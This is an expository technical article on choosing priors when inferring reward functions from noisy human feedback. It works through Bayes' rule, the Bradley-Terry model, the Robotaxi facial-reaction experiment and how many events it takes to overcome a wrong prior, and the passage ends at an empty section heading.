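# Choosing a prior when inferring reward functions from noisy human feedback

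## What is inferred, and where the prior enters

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries to infer what a person wants from how they behave. It represents what they want as a reward function, which gives each event, state or outcome a number for how good it is for the person. For example, an office robot that carries coffee to desks can cross a pale carpet or go the long way round, and it occasionally spills. A reward function gives each of these outcomes a number, and the robot can then look for the behaviour that earns the highest total. A reward function's reward ranking is the order in which it places the outcomes, regardless of how far apart their numbers are.

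Someone could write the reward function by hand, but people leave things out. An owner who rewards deliveries and nothing else gets a robot that crosses the carpet every time, because the formula doesn't include the carpet. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat even a written reward function as evidence about what its designer intended, alongside many other sources, such as someone pushing a robot aside, someone pressing the off switch, or a row of shoes that somebody has lined up by the door.

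Reactions, comparisons and demonstrations are the main kinds of feedback, and each is noisy in a different way. Facial reactions take no extra effort, since people scowl and smile at machines anyway, but they are hard to interpret. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the Robotaxi experiment, which inferred reward rankings from the faces of people watching a simulated taxi. The paper notes that a smile can mean satisfaction or frustration, and that it can come before the event it is about or well after it. It also notes that some expressions last less than half a second, and that in an ordinary room the person may be reacting to something else.

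In a comparison, a person sees two behaviours (or two chatbot answers) and picks the one they think is better. Researchers usually assume that people make more mistakes when the two are close in value. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds that people may also make mistakes when the difference is large but hard to notice, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. A near-even split of votes therefore can't by itself distinguish a small difference from one that is hard to notice.

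In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates a task and the system looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that people rarely perform a task perfectly. For example, someone late for a meeting may steer a robot straight over a carpet they care about.

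### Bayes' rule for reward functions

With feedback this noisy, it is risky to settle on the first reward function that fits. A Bayesian system keeps a list of candidate reward functions, the ones it treats as possible before it sees any feedback, and gives each a probability. That starting probability is the prior, P(R). The likelihood, P(F | R), is the probability of the observed feedback F if R were the true reward function. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of R after the feedback:

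P(R | F) = P(F | R) × P(R) / P(F)

The denominator is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. It is often hard to compute, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* entry builds its account on ratios between hypotheses, where the denominator cancels. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For two candidates R₁ and R₂ and separate pieces of feedback f₁, f₂ and so on:

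log( P(R₁ | F) / P(R₂ | F) ) = log( P(R₁) / P(R₂) ) + Σ log( P(fᵢ | R₁) / P(fᵢ | R₂) )

The posterior log odds equal the prior log odds plus the sum of the log likelihood ratios. The sum is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent of one another once the reward function is fixed. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify this independence for demonstrations by assuming that the expert follows one unchanging policy. Independence is harder to justify for facial expressions, because a bad mood can influence every frown in an hour. A system that adds up those frowns as separate evidence will become overconfident.

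Suppose the coffee robot is considering two candidate reward functions. Under "carpet" the person prefers the long route, and under "speed" the short one. The designer thinks most people are in a hurry and gives "carpet" a prior of 0.2. The robot then receives three pieces of feedback. All logarithms are natural.

| | Probability under "carpet" | Probability under "speed" | Ratio | Log of ratio |
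|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1/4 | −1.386 |
| The person frowns as the robot crosses the carpet | 0.60 | 0.40 | 3/2 | +0.405 |
| The person picks the long route in a comparison | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | +1.386 |
| The person steers the robot over the carpet | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1/2 | −0.693 |
| Posterior | 0.43 | 0.57 | 3/4 | −0.288 |

The feedback alone adds +1.099 to the log odds, which is odds of 3 to 1 for "carpet". A designer who started from even odds would end with a probability of 0.75 for "carpet". For a designer who started from 0.2, "speed" is still more probable after the same feedback, so the two designers' robots rank the routes in opposite orders. More feedback would bring the two designers' probabilities closer together. A second identical batch would raise the second designer's log odds to +0.811 and the probability of "carpet" to 0.69, because the prior is added only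 once while each batch of feedback adds to the sum. But with only a handful of observations, the prior can easily be the largest term.

If a candidate reward function starts with probability zero, nothing the person does can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by zero. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide to the theorem, explains this in log odds, where probability zero is minus infinity and no finite amount of evidence can change it. Leaving a reward function off the list of candidates has the same effect. If the person objects to deliveries during meetings, and no candidate depends on the time of day, the system will attribute those frowns to whichever listed candidate explains them least badly.

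### Where the likelihoods come from

The likelihoods in the table were stipulated; a real system needs a model of how people produce feedback. The most common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of value:

P(c | R) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, and the sum runs over every option c′ that was open to them. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the feedback follows the reward function. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they pick the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people settle for choices whose average reward is within some margin of the best option's. Of all the choice distributions that meet this condition, the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which assumes the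 least beyond the condition itself. A wider margin means a lower β.

Kinds of feedback differ mostly in the set of options the person chooses from. In a comparison, the options are the two items shown. In a demonstration, they are all the paths the person could have taken, which the system has to guess, and a wrong guess can make the inferred reward wrong. Jeon and colleagues fit praise and punishment into the same scheme by treating them as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do. For tasks with many steps, Ramachandran and Amir replace the reward of an option with the total reward that would follow from it if the person acted optimally afterwards. The Boltzmann model is still in regular use. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to both demonstrations and comparisons.

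For a choice between two options, with β set to 1, the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

log( P(A over B) / P(B over A) ) = R(A) − R(B)

The log odds of preferring A equal the difference in reward. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, uses the same model to rate sports teams. Each team has a positive strength, and the logarithm of that strength corresponds to the reward.

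The formula gives exactly the coffee robot's probabilities in the table if each candidate reward function values its favoured route one unit above the other, and β is 0.405 for the frown, 1.386 for the comparison and 0.693 for the demonstration. Each piece of feedback then shifts the log odds up or down by its own β, and the designer's 1-to-4 prior against "carpet" shifts them as much as the comparison does. Halving all three values of β would halve the feedback's total shift, to about 0.55, and leave the prior's contribution unchanged. An infinite β turns feedback into hard constraints. If the person then makes one mistake, the true reward function gets a likelihood of zero, and no later feedback can raise its probability again.

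Real votes depart slightly from the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each item one reward, so the log odds around any loop (A against B, B against C, C against A) must sum to zero. Xing checked this using 15,001 decisive votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from pairs of models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the squared variation in the log odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). As Xing notes, pooling many voters and prompts can create loops by itself, so the result is evidence against a single reward function for the whole crowd but doesn't show whether each voter has one.

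### From a posterior to a ranking

A posterior spreads probability over candidates, but a robot that has to act usually needs a single reward function. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the candidate with the highest posterior probability. The posterior mean is the average of the candidates, weighted by their posterior probability. For the coffee robot, suppose each candidate assigns a reward of 1 to its favoured route and 0 to the other. The MAP estimate is then "speed", which assigns 1 to the short route and 0 to the long one. The posterior mean assigns them 0.57 and 0.43. Both rank the short route first, but only the posterior mean shows that the candidates' probabilities were close.

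Ramachandran and Amir recommend the posterior mean for most purposes. It minimises the expected squared error, and they argue that the MAP estimate represents the posterior poorly when the posterior has several separate peaks, as it usually does in inverse reinforcement learning. Under a uniform prior, which gives every candidate the same probability, the MAP estimate is the candidate with the highest likelihood.

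To score an inferred ranking against the true one, Cui and colleagues use Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Three items make three pairs, so tau can take only four values. If the person's true order is long route, short route, spill, the six possible answers score as follows.

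| Inferred order, best first | Inverted pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| long, short, spill | 0 | 1 |
| short, long, spill | 1 | 1/3 |
| long, spill, short | 1 | 1/3 |
| short, spill, long | 2 | −1/3 |
| spill, long, short | 2 | −1/3 |
| spill, short, long | 3 | −1 |

Swapping two neighbours puts one pair in the wrong order and lowers tau to 1/3. The six scores average zero, which is the expected score for random guessing. Tau ignores the size of the gaps, so a system that rates a spill as slightly worse than a dirty carpet gets the same score as one that rates it as a hundred times worse.

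### Reward functions that fit equally well

Suppose no option in any of the feedback involves a spill. One candidate reward function gives a spill −1, another gives it −100, and both give the routes the same rewards. Every frown and every choice is then equally probable under both, so each log likelihood ratio is zero and the posterior odds between the two equal the prior odds. The difference between them is unidentifiable, meaning that no amount of this feedback can reveal it. Other differences are unidentifiable because of the form of the model. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves all Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every reward while halving β. Demonstrations can also be ambiguous, as when Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who keeps returning to a state from which the next step leads at random to one of three places. A high reward at any of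 the three would explain the habit. When feedback cannot distinguish between candidates, a Bayesian system relies on the prior to choose among them.

Often the choice between candidate rewards does not matter. Skalse and colleagues show that ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining candidates lead to the same behaviour, but that it can cause problems when a system learns its rewards in one environment and acts on them in another. The two views of spilling lead to the same route when the floor is dry, but to different routes when it is wet. A prior can also favour the wrong candidate. Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate what people value from what they happened to notice and what they pick by habit, and that neither more votes nor a prior over rewards will fix this by itself. Separating them requires outside information, such as how closely people were looking when they voted.

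## Turning facial reactions into a belief about rewards

In the Robotaxi experiment, Cui and colleagues wrote the reward function, so they knew the correct reward ranking in advance. They paid people according to that function, filmed their faces, and then tried to recover the ranking from the film.

### The game and its observers

Robotaxi is a game on an eight-by-eight grid. At each step a vehicle goes straight, left or right. Driving onto a passenger earns +6, hitting a roadblock earns −1, hitting a parked car earns −5, and everything else earns 0. An episode starts with two objects of each type. When the vehicle reaches an object, that object disappears, and another of the same type appears on a random free square two steps later.

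Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, each watched three episodes. They started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each episode. Every passenger then earned them $6, every roadblock cost $1 and every parked car cost $5, and at the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card. The payments gave them a reason to want what the game rewarded, so the researchers could label each reaction with a known reward. Before watching, each person drove the vehicle in a practice round so that surprise at the rules would not affect their later reactions.

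In earlier experiments, researchers had asked people to teach a system with their faces. Cui and colleagues wanted spontaneous reactions, so they told participants only that their reactions were being "recorded for research purposes".

The vehicle switched at random among three plans: heading for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It picked each plan with equal probability at the start and after each pickup, and at every step it had a 10% chance of picking again. A vehicle that drove well would have given people few crashes to react to, and the researchers hoped that the sudden changes of course would also provoke more reactions.

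### What the faces revealed

Before relying on a neural network, six of the authors tried the task themselves. Each watched one shortened episode per participant, with coloured masks hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three object types from the participant's reactions. Their average Kendall's tau scores ranged from −0.176 to 0.569, with a mean of 0.209. With three items, a mean tau of 0.209 corresponds to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, and 0.569 to about 78%. Only the best author did significantly better than chance (p = 0.004, against a threshold of 0.0083 after correcting for six tests). The faces evidently held some information about the rewards, but most of the authors could not extract it reliably.

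Two of the authors also marked every smile, frown, nod and similar gesture in the videos without seeing the game. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, most often by about a second and a half. Smiles were common but did not track reward, although several earlier systems had counted every smile as approval. Gesture timing looked much the same around −1 and −5 events. A single gesture could therefore help tell a passenger from a crash, but it was poor evidence about which kind of crash had happened.

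### The reaction mapping

The reaction mapping is the neural network that turns a stretch of video into probabilities over reward values. Its input comes from OpenFace 2.0, an existing face-analysis program, which estimates head position and the activity of individual facial muscles in each frame, at 30 frames a second. To detect nods and head shakes, the researchers subtracted the head's average position and measured how fast the remainder oscillated. They then merged neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each feature.

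For each event, the network receives 13 merged frames, starting at the event. The researchers chose this window because it performed best in a random search over options that ran from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. The network receives no frames from before the event, so it misses any expression of hope or dread as the vehicle approaches an object. It also cannot interpret a reaction until the window ends.

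The network outputs a probability distribution over the rewards +6, −1 and −5. Training penalised the network for giving low probability to the true reward, getting its sign wrong, and failing to predict the gestures that the authors had marked. Predicting gestures was an auxiliary task, meant to help the network learn useful features from a small dataset. The network never receives the state of the game, so researchers can try it on other tasks.

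Cui and colleagues also trained networks to predict longer-term quantities, such as whether an action was optimal or how much better it was than the alternatives. The networks overfitted and never beat a constant guess on new data. The researchers suspect this happened because two nearly identical moments of video could have different labels. Events with non-zero rewards were easier to separate because uneventful steps usually lay between them.

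### Updating six candidate rankings

The system is given the three rewards, +6, −1 and −5, but not which object has which. They can be assigned in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, which gives six candidate reward functions, each with its own ranking. Cui and colleagues gave each a prior of 1/6, except in a separate test of other priors.

Write m for a candidate ranking, q for the type of event (passenger, roadblock or parked car) and x for the person's reaction. The update rule is:

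P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

The paper's derivation starts by writing the joint probability of all three in two ways:

P(q, x, m) = P(q | x, m) P(x | m) P(m)

P(q, x, m) = P(m | q, x) P(q | x) P(x)

It then assumes that P(x | m) = P(x), meaning that knowing the ranking without knowing which event occurred gives no information about the reaction. Setting the two lines equal and cancelling P(x) gives the update rule, whose denominator, P(q | x), is the same for every ranking. For P(q | x, m), the system uses the network's output for the reward that m assigns to the event.

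Suppose the vehicle hits a roadblock, and from the person's face the network gives +6 a probability of 0.20, −1 a probability of 0.45 and −5 a probability of 0.35. Each ranking's probability is multiplied by the probability of the reward it assigns to roadblocks, so a ranking that assigns −1 is multiplied by 0.45. The vehicle then picks up a passenger, and the network gives the same three rewards probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. These figures are invented, but the experiment used the same steps. The first row is the true ranking.

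| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Prior | After the roadblock | After the passenger | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.167 | 0.225 | 0.321 | 1 |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.250 | 1/3 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 1/3 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.071 | −1/3 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.125 | −1/3 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.167 | 0.225 | 0.161 | −1 |

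After two events, the true ranking is the most probable. The second most probable ranking also puts passengers first but swaps the two kinds of crash. The odds are 9 to 7 in favor of the true ranking, entirely because the network gave −1 a slightly higher probability than −5 after the roadblock. The passenger event didn't affect these odds because both rankings assign it +6. If the network gave −1 and −5 equal probabilities after every crash, the odds between these two rankings would never change from the prior.

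### A hidden prior in the network's output

The update rule works only if the types of event are about equally frequent, a condition the derivation leaves unstated. Cui and colleagues justify P(x | m) = P(x) by noting that the person sees the reward. But if most events are roadblocks, frowns will be more common when roadblocks are worth −5 than when they are worth +6, so the ranking affects which reactions to expect. If the three types are equally frequent, every ranking implies the same mix of rewards, a third of each, and therefore the same mix of reactions, so the assumption holds.

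Event frequencies also affect the network's output. A classifier learns how common each class was in its training data as well as what each class looks like. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) sets this out with Bayes' theorem. In the notation of the Robotaxi experiment, where h is the network's output, r is a reward and π(r) is the share of training events with that reward:

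h(r | x) = P(x | r) × π(r) / P(x)

To update on a reaction, the system needs the likelihood, P(x | r). If it uses h instead, it also multiplies in π(r), the training frequency of whatever reward the candidate assigns to the event. Over a series of events q₁, q₂ and so on, this adds an extra term to the log odds of one ranking over another:

extra log odds of m₁ over m₂ = Σ log( π(m₁(qᵢ)) / π(m₂(qᵢ)) )

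Here m₁(qᵢ) is the reward that ranking m₁ assigns to event qᵢ. This term acts as a hidden prior. Unlike an ordinary prior, it enters the log odds with every observation, so more feedback doesn't dilute it.

Suppose 60% of the training events had a reward of +6 and 20% had each of the other two rewards, and the network learned nothing about faces. It will output 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for every reaction. The vehicle now hits five roadblocks, picks up three passengers and hits two parked cars. The ranking that assigns +6 to roadblocks and −1 to passengers becomes nine times as probable as the true one, although the faces contributed nothing. After twice as many events in the same proportions, it is 81 times as probable. It is easy to produce a network like this by accident. When Cui and colleagues trained a larger network directly on the video, its training loss never fell below the loss from always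 outputting the label frequencies.

The extra term is zero if the three rewards were equally common in training. It also cancels if the events in use occur in equal numbers, because each ranking then includes each training frequency equally often. It distorts the inferred belief only when both the training frequencies and the event counts are uneven.

In Robotaxi both were probably close to even. The vehicle chose among its three plans with equal probability, each plan aimed at a different type of object, and the game kept replacing whatever the vehicle collected. The balance is unlikely to be exact, though, because a parked car is the worst thing to hit under two of the three plans and a passenger is the worst under none, so the vehicle probably ran into passengers slightly more often. If the shares were 36% passengers, 34% roadblocks and 30% parked cars in both training and testing, then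 over 40 events the hidden prior would favour the true ranking over the one that swaps passengers and parked cars by about 1.5 to 1. It favours the true ranking because the test episodes have the same rewards and the same mix of events as the training episodes. This may have made the results look slightly better, but an effect of this size could not change them much unless the faces gave almost no evidence.

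Another application could easily have a less balanced mix of good and bad events. A competent robot makes few mistakes, so a network trained on reactions to it would learn mostly from good events. The mix would also be uneven during use, because a robot that acts on its current beliefs will keep returning to whatever it estimates is best.

One remedy is to divide each output by the training frequency of its class. Speech recognisers that combine a neural network with a model of sound sequences do this routinely. As *Information Theoretic Analysis of DNN-HMM Acoustic Modeling* (2017) describes, they count how often each speech state occurs in the training data and use the counts to convert the network's outputs into scaled likelihoods. Sometimes the user wants the outputs to change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a medical classifier, whose results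 should change during an outbreak because the disease has become more common. But that adjustment should use the class frequencies where the system is used, and a reward learner should make it once, explicitly, through its prior. Dividing by the training frequencies also doesn't correct a network's overconfidence, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* notes is common.

Wirth, Toth and Arvaneh (2023), in *Bayesian learning from multi-way EEG feedback for robot navigation and target identification*, avoided the problem by measuring the classifier's errors. A simulated robot had to work out which square of a grid a person had in mind, using recordings of brain activity made while people watched a cursor move towards or away from a target. For each person, the researchers tabulated how often the classifier gave each output after each kind of move and used those frequencies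 as the likelihoods. If a classifier outputs "moved closer" too often, that output is common after every kind of move, so it changes the belief very little. Starting from a uniform prior over 400 squares, the robot identified the right one in 98% of runs at the strictest setting. A strategy that trusted only the latest output identified it in 6.4% of runs.

### How accurate the inferred rankings were

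For the main test, Cui and colleagues held out one episode from each of the 17 participants. They started from the uniform prior, updated on every event in the episode and took the MAP estimate. Its tau was significantly above zero, the expected score for guessing, with p = 0.0024 for the network trained with the auxiliary task and p = 0.0207 for the one trained without it. This is good evidence that the faces contributed information. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on strangers, because the network had trained on other episodes of the same 17 people. In a separate comparison, the network generally did badly on the participants whose faces the six authors had also found hard to read, which may be because some people show less on their faces.

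The researchers also applied the mapping to a robot arm sorting rubbish, where the reward was +2 for recycling a can and −1 for putting anything else in the bin. They reduced the network's output to a score for how positive each moment looked. For each of eight recorded movements, they averaged this score over time and across 14 of the same participants. Ranking the movements by average score gave an order that correlated with the true one (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034). Averaging over many people probably helped by reducing the effect of each person's quirks.

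Ten further trials used new people and a vehicle that learned as it drove. After each reaction, the system updated its six probabilities, and the vehicle followed a nearly optimal plan for the most probable ranking. Nine of the ten trials ended with a positive total reward. In seven trials, the rankings that were most probable at the end lead to optimal driving. In three, nearly all the probability was on the two rankings that put passengers first.

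These trials took place during the pandemic, in the homes of the authors' friends. The participants had no practice round and weren't paid, so they had less reason to care about the score. Cui and colleagues suspect that both changes made the results worse. They call the evaluation preliminary, and ten informal trials are too few to show how often the method would work for strangers.

### Later work on unintended feedback

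Cui and colleagues filmed people who sat alone in a room with nothing else to watch. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university corridor for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup. Across the 43 errors analysed, the robot's 49 users consistently reacted to the mistakes, but in varied ways. They also reacted to one another, to passers-by and to their phones. Laughter accompanied 35% of the errors, but it also occurred outside the errors in 33% of the interactions. These percentages are not directly comparable, because an error is much shorter than an interaction, but they fit the earlier finding that a smile is weak evidence about reward.

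Reading the faces of strangers is still hard. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports success at detecting repeated errors, but it doesn't test the models on people who weren't in the training data. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams had to judge from webcam video whether a new person was watching something go wrong. The organisers' own network had a balanced accuracy of 0.504, where guessing scores 0.5. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers' network on at least one of the tasks.

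The competition's training data was also imbalanced, with failures making up 86.9% of the clips. The organisers weighted their network's training to counter this, but it still predicted "failure" most of the time. A reward learner that treated such predictions as likelihoods would become more confident of failure with almost every clip.

Other researchers have used brain signals instead of faces. When a person notices a mistake, their brain involuntarily produces a pattern of electrical activity called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can record (electroencephalography, or EEG). Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a network to estimate the probability of this signal and gave a simulated robot arm a reward of 1 minus that probability. Late in training, the arm completed its task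 39% of the time. An arm rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded, and one with a detailed hand-written reward succeeded 54% of the time. The researchers replayed brain recordings from an earlier experiment with 12 people to match the arm's behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the method works with someone watching live.

It has been hard to tell from brain signals how bad an event was. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used infrared light to measure blood flow at the front of the brain while 25 people watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple games. Their classifiers' average F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, was 67% when separating good performance from bad and 46% with three grades of performance. Adjusting the classifiers with a little data from the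 person being measured raised these scores by 17% and 41% respectively, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from differences between people.

In a follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used these signals to train a simulated robot. It learned faster when the signal adjusted its estimates of how much total reward each action would bring, but adding the signal to the reward itself made little or no difference. The training labels recorded whether the robot had acted well by the standard of a near-optimal program, not what the watcher thought of it, so a person with unusual preferences could be misread.

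In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 20 people in a driving simulator. They trained a network to predict from the road scene alone whether the brain would respond strongly, so the system needs no recordings after training. They set the threshold for a strong response so that half of the training examples fell on each side, which keeps the network from learning that one answer is more common. They then penalised a simulated car for entering scenes with a high predicted response, and it became better at avoiding collisions. However, the signal marks surprise or mental effort, so a driver may also respond strongly to something they like.

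Researchers can now use more kinds of signal and have begun testing them on strangers and in public places. None of these studies compares different priors over reward functions. The brain-signal systems from 2025 and 2026 mostly feed the decoded signal straight into the learning algorithm, without a list of candidate rewards, so they have no prior to vary. Wirth and colleagues used an explicit prior over target squares but kept it uniform throughout. Kim and colleagues varied how heavily the brain signal counted alongside the task's own reward, and the largest of their three weights, 0.7, worked best. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), which also used recordings from 12 people, the best weight was 0.3.

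## How the starting prior changed the inferred ranking

In an appendix, Cui and colleagues tested whether their system could recover from a bad prior. They kept the film and the network the same and changed only the starting probabilities of the six rankings.

The researchers first pooled the network's outputs for the events in the 17 held-out episodes. In each run, the system started from one of the priors, drew events from the pool at random without replacement, and updated its six probabilities. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results for each number of events drawn.

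They tested six priors of four kinds. One was uniform. The others each gave one ranking a higher probability p and divided the rest equally among the remaining five rankings. The favored ranking was the true one, its reverse, or the second-best one. The reversed ranking puts parked cars first, roadblocks second and passengers last. The second-best ranking, called the swapped ranking below, correctly puts passengers first but swaps roadblocks and parked cars.

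With enough events, the system recovered the true ranking from four of the six priors. The hardest prior gave the swapped ranking a probability of 0.9, so it was presumably one of the two failures. Some of the successes were easy, because the uniform prior favoured no ranking and at least one other prior already favoured the true one. So at most four priors favoured a wrong ranking, and the system recovered from at most two of them.

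### Two measures of recovery

The first measure was the Kendall's tau of the most probable ranking, averaged over the runs. In a single run, tau changes only when a different ranking becomes the most probable. For example, if the probability of the swapped ranking falls from 0.9 to 0.5, tau stays at 1/3.

The second measure also picks up gradual changes. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. For a belief b and a target t, both giving probabilities to the rankings m:

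D(b, t) = Σ b(m) × log( b(m) / t(m) )

If the target gave the true ranking a probability of 1, this divergence would be infinite for any belief that was less than certain. Cui and colleagues used a softened target instead, in which a ranking's probability depends on its tau:

t(m) = exp(λ τ(m)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger λ puts more of the target's probability on the true ranking. With λ = 3, chosen here for illustration, the true ranking gets a probability of 0.763, each ranking with a tau of 1/3 gets 0.103, each with −1/3 gets 0.014, and the reversed ranking gets 0.002.

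Because the target is softened, a system that becomes certain of the true ranking overshoots it and ends with a divergence of 0.27 instead of zero. The softened target also gives the swapped ranking the same probability as the ranking that puts roadblocks first, although putting roadblocks first would send the vehicle straight at them.

A prior of 0.9 on the swapped ranking was harder to overcome than a prior of 0.9 on the reversed ranking, even though the prior on the reversed ranking starts much further from the truth on both measures. Its tau is −1, compared with 1/3 for the prior on the swapped ranking, and with λ = 3 its divergence is 5.42, compared with 1.90.

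### Why the nearly correct prior was harder to escape

An illustrative calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the network gives the same output for every event of a given type. These figures are invented:

| Event | Probability of +6 | Probability of −1 | Probability of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Roadblock | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Parked car | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

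This network distinguishes passengers from crashes fairly well but barely distinguishes the two kinds of crash. If one wrong ranking starts with a prior probability of 0.9, the other five, including the true one, start with 0.02 each. The wrong ranking is then favored over the true one by 45 to 1, or 3.81 in log odds.

Suppose the prior favours the swapped ranking. Passengers don't change the odds, because both rankings give them +6. Each crash into a roadblock or parked car shifts the log odds towards the true ranking by log(0.42/0.38), or 0.10. After 38 crashes the true ranking is still slightly behind, and the 39th puts it ahead.

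If the prior favours the reversed ranking, each passenger shifts the log odds towards the true ranking by log(0.60/0.20), or 1.10, and each parked car shifts them by log(0.42/0.20), or 0.74. Roadblocks make no difference, because both rankings give them −1. After about five passengers or parked cars, the reversed ranking becomes less probable than the true one.

The same calculation works for all five wrong rankings. The table assumes equal numbers of passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, and a prior of 0.9 on the wrong ranking.

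| Wrong ranking, best first | Tau | Average shift in log odds per event | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger, parked car, roadblock (swapped) | 1/3 | 0.067 | 57 |
| Roadblock, passenger, parked car | 1/3 | 0.614 | 6.2 |
| Roadblock, parked car, passenger | −1/3 | 0.647 | 5.9 |
| Parked car, passenger, roadblock | −1/3 | 0.647 | 5.9 |
| Parked car, roadblock, passenger (reversed) | −1 | 0.614 | 6.2 |

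The first two rankings are equally close to the truth by tau, but the first takes nine times as many events to rule out. Tau only counts inverted pairs, whereas Bayes' rule depends on how much the likelihood of the same reactions differs between two rankings. The reactions are almost as likely under the swapped ranking as under the true one. This fits the Robotaxi data, in which people's gestures looked much the same around −1 and −5 events.

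The pattern also appears in problems that don't involve faces. *Learning without recall in directed circles and rooted trees* (2016) shows that when a Bayesian learner has finitely many candidates, how fast it learns in the long run depends on the false candidate hardest to distinguish from the truth. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) gives a simulated example with five options that succeed 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. When the learner tried all five equally often, it gathered about a tenth as much evidence against the 40% option as against the 10% option.

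### How many events it takes to overcome a prior

The calculation follows a general rule:

events needed ≈ log( P(wrong) / P(true) ) / average log likelihood ratio per event

P(wrong) and P(true) are the prior probabilities of the two rankings. The average covers all the events the system receives, including those that cannot distinguish the two rankings. If the likelihoods are correct, this average is a KL divergence between the distributions of feedback expected under each ranking.

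The prior enters the rule through its logarithm, so a more extreme prior takes fewer extra crashes to overcome than one might expect. In the example, overcoming a prior of 0.5 on the swapped ranking takes 17 crashes, a prior of 0.9 takes 39, and a prior of 0.99 takes 62. The number of crashes depends more directly on the network's accuracy. If the network gave the two crash rewards 0.41 and 0.39 instead of 0.42 and 0.38, overcoming the prior of 0.9 would take 77 crashes. Cui and colleagues also found that the system converged faster when they gave the likelihood more weight, which makes each shift larger.

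The network's output varies from one face to the next, so the rule gives only a typical number of crashes. Suppose the shift from each crash still averages 0.10 but has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the crashes are independent. After 39 crashes, the true ranking would have overtaken the swapped one in only about half of the runs. Reaching 84% of runs would take about 84 crashes, compared with 25 when starting from a uniform prior.

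The effect of a wrong prior usually fades with more data. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026), a system observed another learner choosing repeatedly among four options. The researchers gave the system the wrong prior variance for one option. The resulting errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds.

More data helps only if it shifts the log odds towards the truth on average. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose list of candidates doesn't include the truth. Their beliefs concentrate on the candidates whose predictions are closest to what happens, as measured by KL divergence. A badly calibrated network can cause a similar problem even when the true ranking is on the list. If the invented network swapped its outputs for roadblocks and parked cars, each crash would shift the log odds by 0.10 towards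 the swapped ranking, and 39 crashes would outweigh even a prior of 0.9 on the true ranking.

The swapped prior probably failed in the Robotaxi test because, although the pooled faces favoured the true ranking on average, there were too few events to overcome odds of 45 to 1. If the faces had favoured the swapped ranking, the uniform prior and any other prior that gave the two rankings equal probability should have failed too, but there were four successes out of six.

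### What the two errors would cost

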